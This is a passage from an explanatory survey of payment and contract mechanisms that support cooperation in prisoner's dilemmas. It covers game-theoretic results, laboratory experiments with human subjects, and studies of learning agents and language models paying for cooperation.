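| User 1 pays | 1, 1 | 4 − ε, 1 + ε |
| User 1 doesn't pay | 1 + ε, 4 − ε | 1, 1 |

If one user insists on paying, the other gains only ε by giving way. The clash in which both insist on paying and each earns 1 is therefore also an epsilon-equilibrium, although Kolumbus and colleagues don't list it. A payer could make giving way more attractive by offering a larger margin. A user would also avoid the clash if it could fix its policy first, but in the payment game both users choose at the same time.

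### Why neither user ends up worse off

The users' contest can't leave either of them worse off than they would be without payments. Kolumbus and colleagues prove this for every two-player payment game (Theorem 6.1).

In any equilibrium, each user earns at least as much as it would if nobody paid. A user earning less could switch to returning, after each outcome, exactly what the other user pays. The net payment would then be zero after every outcome, so both agents would learn from the original game's payoffs and play as they would without payments. That would raise the user's earnings to the no-payment amount, so it would have a reason to switch.

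In a symmetric dilemma, this guarantees each user at least P, or P − ε in an epsilon-equilibrium. A user can always return the other side's payments because both users have the same cap. But a user who has to return M has nothing left for an offer of its own, so the guarantee goes no higher.

### Promises without a limit

Jackson and Wilkie remove the cap in their 2005 model, where the players are rational people rather than users of learning agents. The players first announce binding promises simultaneously, then play the game once, knowing all the promises. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that play in the second stage must be an equilibrium whatever the promises were.

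Their main example is a public good. Each of two players can contribute one unit at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. A lone contributor gets −1 and the other player gets 4. If neither contributes, both get 0, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

An obvious solution is for each player to offer the other 2 for contributing. Neither then gains by holding back, and the two payments cancel out. But suppose the column player makes this offer and the row player instead promises to pay 1 + ε for every unit that either of them contributes:

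| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 2 − 2ε, 2 + 2ε | −ε, 3 + ε |
| Row doesn't | 3 − ε, ε | 0, 0 |

Row promises to pay column if row itself contributes, which cancels just enough of column's offer that row no longer wants to contribute. Column still contributes, so row gets 3 − ε instead of 2. The matching offers are therefore not an equilibrium.

When promises have no cap, a player can announce a promise that cancels any promise the other makes and adds whatever it would have promised if the other had promised nothing. So in any equilibrium where the players don't randomize over promises, each gets at least its solo payoff, which is the most it could secure if it were the only one able to pay. In the public-good game the solo payoff is T + S − P = 3. The two players would need 6 between them, but the highest possible welfare is 4, so no such equilibrium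 exists. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that the players must randomize over their promises and that the result is inefficient.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the solo payoff is again 3, but mutual cooperation now also gives each player 3, so it survives.

In a symmetric dilemma, then, mutual cooperation has to give each player at least what it could get by buying (D, C):

R ≥ T + S − P, or R + P ≥ T + S.

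A solo payer's other options are to buy (C, C), which yields 2R − T, or not to pay, which yields P. Both payoffs are always less than R. The condition is also sufficient, because each player can protect mutual cooperation by promising to pay T − R if it defects against a cooperator. If the condition fails, no equilibrium without randomization exists, because no outcome produces enough welfare to give both players their solo payoffs.

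The condition can be rearranged as T − R ≤ P − S, and a payer's pledge fails in the capped game exactly when this holds. With a common cap, the public-good game has an epsilon-equilibrium where one user pays and earns 3 − ε while the other gets ε. Without a cap, the second user would cancel that policy and become the payer.

### Pledges that nobody has to pay

The (4, 3, 1, 0) dilemma also has a cooperative equilibrium for learning agents. Each user pledges 1 + ε, owed only when its agent defects against a cooperator:

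| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 3, 3 | 1 + ε, 3 − ε |
| Player 1 plays D | 3 − ε, 1 + ε | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better by ε for each agent, whatever the other does. Each pledge removes one agent's gain from defecting and compensates the other for cooperating with a defector. Both agents learn to cooperate, and in the long run neither user pays anything.

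Neither user can improve on this by more than ε. The bound on a lone payer's earnings still applies, except that player 2's pledge lowers agent 2's payoff from defecting against a cooperator from 4 to 3 − ε, so player 1 can earn at most 3 + ε. The result doesn't depend on a cap.

Kolumbus and colleagues list only the two equilibria in which one user buys (D, C), not this one. In the (4, 3, 1, 0) dilemma, those two would produce a welfare of 4 instead of 6, but they fail because T − R equals P − S.

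Mutual pledges are not stable in the (5, 3, 1, 0) dilemma. A user could withdraw its own pledge, return anything it receives under the other user's pledge, and pay a little over 1 to get (D, C). It would then earn almost 4 instead of 3.

### Limiting the kinds of promise

One way to protect cooperation in such cases is to forbid the promises that undermine it. In economist Hal Varian's compensation mechanism, players can offer to pay only for the other side's cooperation. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) describe it as an alternative to a central planner who sets taxes or transfers, since the players design the payments themselves. Each player wants to offer the smallest amount that will persuade the other to cooperate.

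With learning agents in the (4, 2, 0, −1) dilemma, each user would offer 2 + ε:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 2, 2 | 1 + ε, 2 − ε |
| Player 1 plays D | 2 − ε, 1 + ε | 0, 0 |

Cooperating is dominant for both agents. If user 1 withdrew its offer, agent 2 would defect while agent 1 kept cooperating for user 2's money, so user 1 would earn only 1 + ε. The row player avoided this problem in the public-good game by paying for its own contributions, which Varian's rule doesn't allow.

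*Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate* (Qin, 2005) works out when such a rule succeeds for rational players, and compares it with a rule that allows only pledges of payment from a defector to a cooperator. In a symmetric dilemma, both rules can support cooperation whenever mutual cooperation produces at least as much total welfare as one-sided defection (2R ≥ T + S). This condition holds in many dilemmas where cooperation would fail if players could promise anything.

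The two rules can give different results in asymmetric dilemmas. G is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (T − R), and L is what it loses by cooperating with a defector (P − S). Rewards work only if G is at least as large as L for both players, or no larger than L for both. Pledges work only if the same is true when each player's G is compared with the other player's L. For example, when player 1 has a G of 2 and an L of 3, and player 2 has a G of 4 and an L of 1, rewards fail, but pledges can succeed if mutual cooperation produces the most welfare. Neither rule produces mutual cooperation in the main example, where welfare is higher at (D, C).

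Qin also finds that a pledge must lie between what the defector gains and what the victim loses, R − S. If it exceeded the victim's loss, the victim would rather be betrayed and collect. Common-law courts refuse to enforce agreed damages that exceed the actual harm, so they should accept pledges within these limits.

Jackson and Wilkie suggest a different kind of contract, in which the players split the total payoff evenly after every outcome. Applied to the main example, this gives:

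| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 2/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Player 1 plays D | 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Agent 2 now has a reason to cooperate whatever agent 1 does, and agent 1 learns to defect. Each user earns 1, and neither could earn more by adding payments. Getting both users to sign is difficult because user 1 might hold out for the chance to earn 5/3 as the payer.

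### Giving the bond to a third party

With only two players, a pledge is easy to undo because the recipient can give the money back. Adding a third party makes the pledge harder to undo, even if that party has no moves in the game.

Suppose user 1 promises to pay a large sum K to user 2, and another K to a bond holder, if agent 1 breaks an agreement. User 2 would have to pay 2K to offset the penalty but would receive only K, so it would lose K by undoing the pledge. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with such a third party, two players can support any efficient outcome that leaves both at least as well off as some Nash equilibrium of the original game. This includes mutual cooperation in the public-good game.

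In their construction, each player pledges to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. If anyone announces different promises, both players defect. A player trying to buy (D, C) would have to offset the 2K that the other player owes for cooperating with a defector, but would receive only half of that amount.

Learning agents would have more trouble with this arrangement. They don't read promises, and both (C, C) and (D, D) are stable under these pledges, so they may not learn (C, C). The bond holder also has to stay independent. If it sided with user 2, the pair would receive the full 2K and could return it at no cost.

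### Making promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues start from an idealized rule under which any player can cancel all promises before the game begins. Players could then agree on any division of the highest possible welfare that leaves everyone better off than in the original equilibrium, because if one player tried to exploit the promises, another would cancel them. But binding contracts don't usually give players this veto.

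Their protocol gets nearly the same results without one. In each stage, players add promises up to a small limit. The promises are binding and public, and can include burning money (giving it up without anyone receiving it). The players vote on whether to continue, and a single objection ends the process. They then play the game with the accumulated promises.

In the (4, 2, 0, −1) dilemma, suppose each user can add at most 0.25 to its promises per stage. At each stage, each user promises to burn another 0.25 if its agent defects against a cooperator. After nine stages, such a defection earns 1.75, less than the 2 from cooperating, so (C, C) is an equilibrium. If either user departs from this plan, the process stops and both agents defect. To buy (D, C), a user would have to offer more than 1, but it can add only 0.25 before the process stops.

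The money has to be burned in this example. If defectors instead paid cooperators, cooperating with a defector would become worthwhile once the growing payments passed 1. Mutual defection would then stop being an equilibrium, so the threat of it would no longer keep the users to the plan.

Nine stages aren't quite enough for learning agents. Against a defector, defecting still earns 0 and cooperating earns −1, so the agents could settle on either (C, C) or (D, D). The users could add five more stages, each time promising to burn another 0.25 if both agents defect. Defecting against a defector would then earn −1.25, making cooperation dominant. Nobody could exploit these last stages, because by then no outcome gives a user more than 2 unless the other user pays it.

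Geffner and colleagues show that when transfers are allowed as well, the protocol can also support unequal actions with a fair division. In the main example, the users could agree to play (D, C) and receive 1 each. The theorem excludes certain borderline games in which one small promise can destroy the original equilibrium. It also doesn't determine which division the players choose, and each would like a larger share. Halving the limit per stage roughly doubles the number of stages.

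### Contracts that only destroy value

In *Preplay Losing Contracts*, Fligler (2026) proposes skipping the stages and signing a single contract under which anyone who defects loses a fixed amount, which nobody receives. In Fligler's example, two suspects each face five years in prison if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets ten years. They sign a contract that adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses. Each suspect is now better off staying silent whatever the other does, so both stay silent and serve one year.

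The forfeit has to exceed the larger of T − R and P − S. Confessing saves a suspect one year if the other stays silent and five if the other confesses, so a forfeit worth six years is enough. Since nobody forfeits anything in equilibrium, the suspects have no payment to negotiate and only have to decide whether to sign.

Fligler shows that signing is dominant if the contract binds only when everyone signs, but this result compares the contract with mutual defection. In the (4, 2, 0, −1) dilemma, a user who expects to become the payer would earn almost 3 by refusing to sign and 2 under the contract. Signing is therefore clearly best only if the users have no other way of paying each other.

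### Three or more players

With more than two players, payments between two users can leave a third worse off. Theorem 6.1 no longer applies, because the third user can't undo those payments by returning the ones it receives.

Suppose agent 2 can take an action that lowers user 2's payoff by 1, raises user 1's by 5 and lowers user 3's by 3. Without payments, agent 2 doesn't take it. Now suppose user 3 offers to pay user 2 3 if agent 2 doesn't take the action, and user 1 offers slightly more than 4 if it does. Agent 2 takes the action, because user 2 then gains just over 3. User 1 gains almost 1, and user 3 loses 3. To prevent the action, user 3 would have to pay more than the 3 they lose from it.

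Cooperation is easier to support with three or more players, because each player can pledge money to several others at once. Jackson and Wilkie show that every Nash equilibrium of the original game can then still be supported when players can make promises. They note that this result depends on players acting alone. If all the players but one acted as a group, they could cancel the remaining player's pledges, just as a single opponent can in a two-player game.

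Penalties paid to other players can also cancel out. Fligler describes a three-player dilemma in which everyone gets 7 if all cooperate and, whatever the others do, a player gains 1 by defecting. A penalty of 2 removes the gain from being the only defector. But if all three defect, player 1 pays player 2, player 2 pays player 3, and player 3 pays player 1, so each gets back what it paid. Under Fligler's payment rule, two defectors also pay each other and give the cooperator nothing, so universal defection remains an equilibrium. If the players burned the penalties instead, each would do better by cooperating.

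A veto can stop groups, as well as individuals, from profitably abandoning cooperation. In *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, Kavner (2026) studies votes in which a proposal replaces the default only if everyone ranks it first. In one example, five agents get 4, 1, 3, 2 and 3 from the default and 2, 1, 2, 1 and 11 from the alternative. The fifth agent pays 2, 1 and 1 to the three who would lose from the change, so nobody objects. Kavner proves that under this rule there is always a welfare-maximizing arrangement that no group can profitably overturn.

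### Who enforces the promises?

All these schemes require binding promises and some way of verifying what each agent did. Jackson and Wilkie assume that a court could observe the actions, and mention reputation and deposits with a third party as other ways to enforce payment. They also note that a court might refuse to enforce a pledge that depends only on the promiser's own action, because the other side gives nothing in return (a "lack of consideration" in legal terms). A pledge that also depends slightly on the other side's action could avoid this problem.

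Enforcement is particularly important when agents learn slowly, because a user who could break its promises would be strongly tempted to do so. Suppose player 1 in the main example pays 1/3 + 0.1 for agent 2's cooperation for 10,000 rounds and then stops. If agent 2 runs Hedge, its past payoffs still favor cooperating, and it takes another 3,000 rounds to become as likely to defect as to cooperate. For most of that time, player 1 gets nearly 2 a round without paying.

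Burning money creates a different problem. Fligler notes that an enforcer must be able to collect or destroy what a defector forfeits and make sure that no player keeps it. But once an agent has defected, both users could gain by agreeing to share the money instead of destroying it. Jackson and Wilkie raise this objection to costly threats in general. Payments between players don't have this weakness, because the player who is owed the money has no reason to waive it.

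## Do people pay each other to cooperate when they can?

In laboratory experiments, people cooperate two to ten times as often when they can pay each other to do so. But they still defect in between a quarter and just over half of their choices. Some players offer too little, and some turn down offers that would cost them nothing to accept, apparently because the deal is unequal.

Most of these experiments test Varian's compensation mechanism, in which each player can offer to pay the other, but only for cooperating. Both players see the offers before they choose their actions.

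Andreoni and Varian (1999) ran the first test in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*. Their subjects played 15 rounds of an ordinary dilemma and then 25 rounds of a version with offers of payment. Charness and colleagues followed with *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, which used three dilemmas with unequal payoffs. Their 144 participants each played 25 rounds for a few dozen cents a round, and two-thirds of them could make offers. Saijo, Masuda and Yamakawa (2018) used a symmetric dilemma in *Approval Mechanism to Solve Prisoner's Dilemma*. Sixty of their subjects played 19 rounds with offers, never meeting the same partner twice, and 20 others played without offers.

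| Experiment | Player 1's T, R, P, S | Player 2's T, R, P, S | Cooperation without offers | With offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Varian | 9, 6, 3, 0 | 11, 7, 4, 0 | 26% | 50.5% |
| Charness and colleagues, Game 1 | 52, 40, 28, 8 | 60, 52, 24, 8 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Charness and colleagues, Game 2 | 40, 32, 20, 4 | 60, 52, 24, 8 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Charness and colleagues, Game 3 | 52, 44, 32, 8 | 44, 36, 28, 0 | 10.8% | 42.9% |
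| Saijo and colleagues | 17, 14, 10, 7 | 17, 14, 10, 7 | 7.9% | 75.2% |

Andreoni and Varian compared the same subjects before and after the change, so part of the increase in cooperation could come from simply starting a new phase. In *Contracting in the trust game* (Bracht, 2010), cooperation jumped at the start of a second phase even among subjects whose game hadn't changed, though it soon fell again. The other two experiments avoided this problem by comparing separate groups, and their increases were larger.

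### Did players offer enough?

In Andreoni and Varian's dilemma, player 1 gains 3 by defecting and player 2 gains 4, whatever the other does. Theory therefore predicts that player 1 will offer 4 and player 2 will offer 3, which leaves both indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If offers must be whole numbers, offers of 5 and 4 are also an equilibrium, and each player then gains 1 by cooperating.

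According to Saijo and colleagues, about a third of Andreoni and Varian's subjects had difficulty reaching the predicted play even after 20 rounds with offers. Andreoni and Varian call the support for the mechanism encouraging, but suggest that subjects' tastes for cooperation and equity may interact with its incentives. The predicted offers make the outcome less equal, since mutual cooperation gives the players 6 and 7 before payments and 5 and 8 afterwards.

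Charness and colleagues chose dilemmas that are harder for the players, because a player gains less by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. In Game 1, player 1 gains 12 by defecting against a cooperator and 20 by defecting against a defector. An offer between those two amounts makes cooperating the best reply to cooperation but not to defection. Both (C, C) and (D, D) are then equilibria, and the players have to coordinate on one of them.

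In theory, players should cooperate in Game 1 if player 1 offers between 8 and 16 and player 2 offers between 12 and 20. In Game 2, the range is 8 to 16 for both. In Game 3, it extends to 28 for player 1 and 24 for player 2, as long as the two offers aren't too far apart. Offers above these ranges would also produce cooperation, but the player could save money by offering less.

Players' offers made mutual cooperation an equilibrium in 820 of 1,200 pairings, and were within the predicted range in 632 of those. Even with offers in this range, both players cooperated in only 54% of pairings in Game 1, 60% in Game 2 and 29% in Game 3. Cooperating is worth less in Game 3, where it raises the total payoff from 60 to 80, compared with 52 to 92 in Game 1. It is also riskier, since a player who cooperates with a defector loses 24 or 28 before payments.

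The number of options players have may be a bigger obstacle than a second equilibrium. Midler, Figuières and Willinger (2013), in *Choice overload, coordination and inequality*, tested an adapted version of the mechanism and found that giving players more options made it less effective, but additional equilibria didn't. Inequality between the players' outcomes also played a key role.

Saijo and colleagues also think that the number of possible offers makes the mechanism hard to use. They compared it with an approval rule under which each player sees the other's action and can reject it. If either player does, both get the payoff from mutual defection. Players then have only a yes-or-no decision to make, and cooperation averaged 93.2%. In the sessions with offers, only 42% of pairings followed the play that standard theory predicts. Unlike the compensation mechanism, however, the approval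 rule requires someone to be able to undo what the players have done.

### Which offers do people turn down?

An offer that exactly covers the gain from defecting leaves the other player with the same payoff from cooperating or defecting. If both players in Game 1 offer 12 and player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 40 from either action, but player 2 gets 52 if player 1 cooperates and 20 if not. Charness and colleagues compare this to a zero offer in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. A responder who is offered zero loses nothing by rejecting, and can punish the proposer's selfishness by doing so.

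Subjects' cooperation rate was 18 to 38 percentage points higher when both offers were above the minimum needed to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium than when at least one was exactly at that minimum. Subjects were also more likely to cooperate the more they were offered, but the amount they had offered to pay had no measurable effect.

The data from Saijo and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison. In their dilemma, a player who is offered 3 is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. When both players offered 3, both cooperated in 48 of 53 pairings. In 141 other pairings, one player offered 3, the other offered 4, and the player who offered 3 cooperated. The player who offered 4 would get 13 either way, but defected in 83 of these pairings, which reduced the other player's payoff from 15 to 11. Players who offer 4 may differ from those who offer 3 in other ways, but most people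 in this position chose to hurt someone who had offered less than they had, when doing so didn't change their own payoff.

Equal payments also worked well in the asymmetric games. For offers within the predicted range, Charness and colleagues report these rates of mutual cooperation:

| Effect of the offers on the payoffs from mutual cooperation | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider gap | 40% | 47% | 23% |
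| No change (equal offers) | 77% | 67% | 35% |
| Narrower gap | 52% | 61% | 32% |

Equal offers cancel out, so they leave the original inequality in place. If people cared only about equal final payoffs, offers that narrow the gap should have done best. Charness and colleagues note that the models of social preferences available at the time don't explain this result, and suggest that equal offers may make cooperation seem more likely. Two of the figures for Game 1 are based on only 20 to 22 pairings.

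Narrowing the gap made players more likely to cooperate only when the change favored them. Players who would lose from greater equality didn't respond to it, so this looks more like self-interest than a general preference for fairness.

Players made 358 pairs of offers in the range that narrowed the gap and 170 that widened it. Charness and colleagues give totals of 631 and 283, which count most of these pairs twice. The imbalance is weaker evidence that players preferred to narrow the gap than it seems, because 65 of the 81 possible pairs in the range for Game 1 narrow it. In Game 2, where the range favors neither direction, 122 pairs narrowed the gap and 30 widened it, which suggests that players preferred to narrow it. In Game 3, slightly more pairs widened the gap than narrowed it.

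### When only one player can pay

The compensation mechanism lets both sides pay, whereas only one side can pay in the main example. The closest laboratory parallel to the main example is Bracht's experiment, though it uses a trust game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. It has two players, an investor and an allocator. The investor can keep 2 or invest it. If the investor invests, the allocator gets 8 and can keep it all or share it equally. Before the investor decides, the allocator can make a binding offer to pay the investor for investing.

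A self-interested allocator would offer 2, or 3 to make sure that the investor gains, and then keep the rest. An offer of 2 leaves the investor with 2 and the allocator with 6. Bracht assigned 60 participants to each of four versions, with different limits on the offer, and had them play 10 rounds after 5 rounds of the basic game:

| Largest offer allowed | Investors who invested | Allocators who shared |
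|---|---|---|
| No offers | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 55.7% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 13.5% |

Compared with the version without offers, investment was significantly higher only when allocators could offer 3, which was more than investors needed to break even. In that version, about four-fifths of investors invested in the final rounds. Bracht concludes that fairness concerns weaken the incentives. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each version had only three or four sessions and investment rates already differed between the groups before offers were introduced.

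Allocators also shared much less once they could offer 2 or more. Bracht sees this as a sign that financial incentives displaced voluntary cooperation. The allocators' behavior resembles the main example, in which the payer buys the other side's cooperation and keeps defecting.

Whether offers are binding seems to matter for people. Casari and Cason compared binding and nonbinding bonuses in a game of joint effort. When players could break their promises, they most often offered a bonus that would split the gains equally, but paid it only about a quarter of the time. Binding offers more than tripled the rate of the most efficient outcome compared with the baseline.

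### How would learning agents respond?

A no-regret agent learns to accept any deal that leaves it better off than refusing would, however unequal the deal is, so unfairness can't keep the agents themselves from cooperating for payment.

It could still do so at the level of the users. In the main example, player 2 might resent receiving just over 1/3 while player 1 gets almost 5/3. Player 2 could then set up its agent to refuse, for instance by overstating how much it loses by cooperating. The subjects in these experiments chose both the offers and the actions, so they acted as both user and agent. Their behavior may be a better guide to what users would offer or accept than to what the users' agents would learn.

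People also have an advantage over simple learning agents because they can react to an offer as soon as they see it. Suppose two Hedge agents had played Andreoni and Varian's 40 rounds. After 15 rounds without offers, defecting would be ahead of cooperating by 45 for agent 1 and by 60 for agent 2. With offers fixed at 5 and 4, cooperating would catch up by only 1 a round, or 25 over the remaining 25 rounds. Both agents would still be more likely to defect than to cooperate when the experiment ended, whereas the human subjects nearly doubled their cooperation.

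People can also coordinate better than learning agents. In 27 pairings in Game 2, both players offered 9, and in 23 of those both cooperated. With these offers, a player earns 1 more by cooperating than by defecting if the other player cooperates, and 7 less if the other defects. Two Hedge agents that started out cooperating half the time would therefore earn 3 less a round on average by cooperating, and would tend to learn to defect. Their users would each have to offer more than 12 to get them to cooperate from the same starting point. Equal offers would cancel out, so they would cost neither user anything in the long run.

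The experiments can't show whether people would compete to be the payer, partly because players could offer payment only for the other player's cooperation. Even with the wider range of promises in Jackson and Wilkie's model, though, these subjects would have had little reason to compete. In Game 1, a lone payer could get at most 36 as player 1 or 40 as player 2, less than the 40 and 52 they would get from mutual cooperation. The same is true of Games 2 and 3, and in the other two experiments a lone payer could get only as much as the predicted offers already provide. But in the (5, 3, 1, 0) dilemma, a lone payer can earn almost 4, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation.

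## Do trained agents and language models pay for cooperation?

Trained agents and language models have both paid for cooperation in experiments. Trained agents have learned to reward others for useful work, and language models that could sign binding payment contracts cooperated 84% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with 10% without contracts. In most of these experiments, the agent has to work out what to pay as well as how to act, or it follows a payment rule that the researchers built in, whereas in the payment game a user fixes the payment in advance and the agent chooses only between C and D.

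### Learning what to pay

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, trained agents to give each other rewards. Their method, LIO, gives each agent a second neural network that sets these gifts. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act, and each agent's gift network sets a reward for every other agent based on what that agent did.
2. Each recipient adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward, including gifts.
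3. The giver calculates how a slightly different gift would have changed the recipient's adjustment, and how that change would have affected the giver's own reward from the game.
4. The giver changes its gifts in the direction that raises its own reward, minus a penalty for giving.

In the main example, a slightly larger gift for cooperating would make agent 2 cooperate more often after its next adjustment, and each extra round of cooperation is worth 5/3 to a defecting agent 1. A LIO agent therefore sets its own gifts to encourage cooperation, as user 1 does with payments in the payment game. Unlike those payments, the gift isn't deducted from the giver's reward. The penalty is meant to make up for this, but does so only approximately.

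One of the test environments was Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent would rather pick apples. By the end of training, some agents mostly cleaned and others mostly picked, and only the pickers gave rewards. Yang and colleagues also tested how a picker rewarded scripted agents. At several points in training, the picker gave significantly more to an agent that removed waste than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. As in the main example, the agent giving rewards got the other agent to do the work and did none itself.

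It's less clear that the payments were necessary. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) found that ordinary learning agents without gifts also reached the highest welfare in this version of Cleanup, where apples grow back quickly and agents can face in only one direction. Yang and colleagues had found that a similar baseline failed. *D3C* also points out that a LIO agent needs access to every other agent's policies and returns, which rival firms would be unlikely to share. The search method from Zhang and colleagues needs only the other agent's actions.

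In another environment, Yang and colleagues found that agents could maintain the right incentives if they explored enough that cooperation was always at some risk of lapsing. This makes sense because a payer whose partner never deviates gets no evidence that its payments are still needed.

### Signing a contract before play

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents agree before the game on a binding contract that sets payments between them. They prove that if the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible welfare. The result covers games with many steps and a changing state, as long as the agents fully observe the state.

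The main example shows why this result is stronger than the payment game's. Suppose one player proposes a contract and the other can accept or reject it. If player 1 proposes, it can offer 1/3 + ε for agent 2's cooperation and keep 5/3 − ε, as before. If player 2 proposes, it can ask for 5/3 − ε whenever agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1 still defects, which leaves player 1 with 1/3 + ε, slightly more than it would get by refusing. Either proposer chooses (D, C), where welfare is 2, and takes nearly all of the gain.

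In the payment game, player 2 can promise only its own money, so the best it can do as the payer is to buy (C, D), where welfare is 1. A contract lets player 2 charge for its own agent's cooperation instead. This is more efficient, but player 1 has to agree, and how the welfare is divided depends heavily on who proposes the contract.

Christoffersen and colleagues also trained deep reinforcement learning agents on several social dilemmas with a contracting stage. They describe practical problems with learning in this setting and propose a training method, MOCA, that led to high welfare.

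### Sharing a fixed part of one's earnings

A contract that lists a payment for every outcome can become unwieldy in a large game. Willis, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, study a simpler agreement in which each player commits once, before play, to give away a fixed share of its earnings. They ask how much the players can keep and still have a reason to cooperate.

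Their two-player example has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose each player keeps a share s of its earnings and gives the rest to the other:

- Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3, and defecting yields 4s.
- Against a defector, cooperating yields 4(1 − s), and defecting yields s + (1 − s) = 1.

Cooperating is better in both cases if s is below 3/4, so each player must give away slightly more than a quarter. More generally, if cooperating gives the other player c and defecting gives the defector d, the players can keep just under c/(c + d). In the cap game, c is 2 and d is 1, so they can keep just under two-thirds.

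If both players cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each still gets 3. But the agreement has to bind both of them. If only player 2 gave away a quarter of its earnings, both would still defect, and player 1 would get 1.25 while player 2 got 0.75. A player acting alone would have to give away more than a third of its earnings to induce the other to cooperate, because the other would still keep everything it gained by defecting.

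Willis and colleagues extend the calculation to larger groups. If each player's cooperation benefits everyone else equally, the share each player can keep falls to c/(c + d(n − 1)) with n players. With c = 3 and d = 1, that is 3/5 for three players and 1/4 for ten. If each player's cooperation benefits only one other player, each can keep 3/4 however large the group is, as long as each gives its transfer to the player whose cooperation it depends on.

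Sharing earnings is a crude way to buy cooperation when payoffs are unequal. In one example from Willis and colleagues, player 1's payoffs are 12, 9, 3 and 0 (apart from a tiny adjustment), three times player 2's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The smallest transfer that makes both cooperate is half of each player's earnings, which leaves them with 6 each. Willis and colleagues note that player 1 might reasonably prefer to defect and give away a third of its earnings, which would leave it with about 8 and player 2 with 4. Player 1 could keep even more, almost 11, by defecting and paying player 2 slightly more than 1 to cooperate, because player 2 gives up only 1 by cooperating with a defector.

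These calculations are about rational players and, like the payment game, assume binding agreements and a shared currency. Their method doesn't apply to the main example, where welfare is highest at (D, C), because their definition of a social dilemma requires that cooperating always raise welfare.

### Payments that follow the rewards

A fixed payment can stop working when the stakes change. If all the payoffs in the main example doubled, agent 2 would lose 2/3 by cooperating, and a payment of just over 1/3 would no longer be enough. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called DRIVE to avoid this problem. After each round, an agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbors. Each neighbor subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. With two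 agents, the one that reported adds this difference to its reward, and its neighbor subtracts it.

Their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Suppose agent 1 has been defecting for a while as agent 2 cooperates, so that agent 2's average is −3. Agent 1 reports 0, and agent 2 returns −3 − 0 = −3. Agent 1 ends up with −3 and agent 2 with 0, which swaps T and S. Cooperating is now better against both a cooperator (−1 instead of −3) and a defector (0 instead of −2). When both agents cooperate, the difference is zero and neither agent transfers anything, as with the mutual pledges described earlier.

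The swap is complete only once agent 2's average has fallen to S. If agent 1 defects for the first time after a long period of cooperation, agent 2's average is still about −1, so agent 1 receives about −1, the same as if it had cooperated. The proof that cooperation is dominant assumes a complete swap, so the incentive not to defect is much weaker at first than in the proof.

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with several other methods, including LIO and MATE. In MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. They tested the methods on the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 150 rounds, a coin-collecting game for two or four agents, and an apple-harvesting game for twelve. They trained each method 20 times, for 4,000 epochs each time. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did best in the coin and harvest games, with DRIVE slightly ahead in the four-agent coin game and MATE slightly ahead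 in the harvest game.

The researchers then changed the size of the rewards during training. In one condition, rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, and in another they shrank to about 2% of it. DRIVE's learning curves barely changed in either. A third condition repeatedly pushed rewards close to zero, and DRIVE's cooperation dipped each time but recovered. LIO held up with four coin collectors but became much less cooperative in the other games. MATE deteriorated in almost every case, sometimes to below the level of agents with no incentives at all.

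MATE's tokens were worth 1, the minimum this dilemma requires (P − S = 1), so any growth in the rewards makes them too small. But this can't fully explain why MATE did worse when rewards grew, since it also did worse when they shrank.

DRIVE shows that a payment rule can adapt to changing stakes, but its agents don't decide whether to follow the rule. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that DRIVE depends on truthful reports. They calculate that a defector that doesn't report its reward keeps T and leaves the cooperator with S. The other agent would presumably learn to defect in response, but a user who cared only about their own earnings would still have some reason to turn off the reports.

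### Language models that can sign contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would agree on payments themselves. They used GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximize its own points and matched every model with every other.

The models played four games: a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the cap game (3, 2, 1 and 0), a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other.

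In the contract condition, each model first proposed payments between the players that depended on their actions. The models then voted, and the proposal with the most approvals went forward. Each model accepted or rejected that proposal, and the payments applied only if everyone accepted. Finally, the models played the game.

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other ways of supporting cooperation. In the repetition condition, the same models played each other repeatedly. In the reputation conditions, they changed partners but could see what a new partner had done before. In the mediation condition, they could let a third party choose for them according to a published plan, which the models also proposed and voted on.

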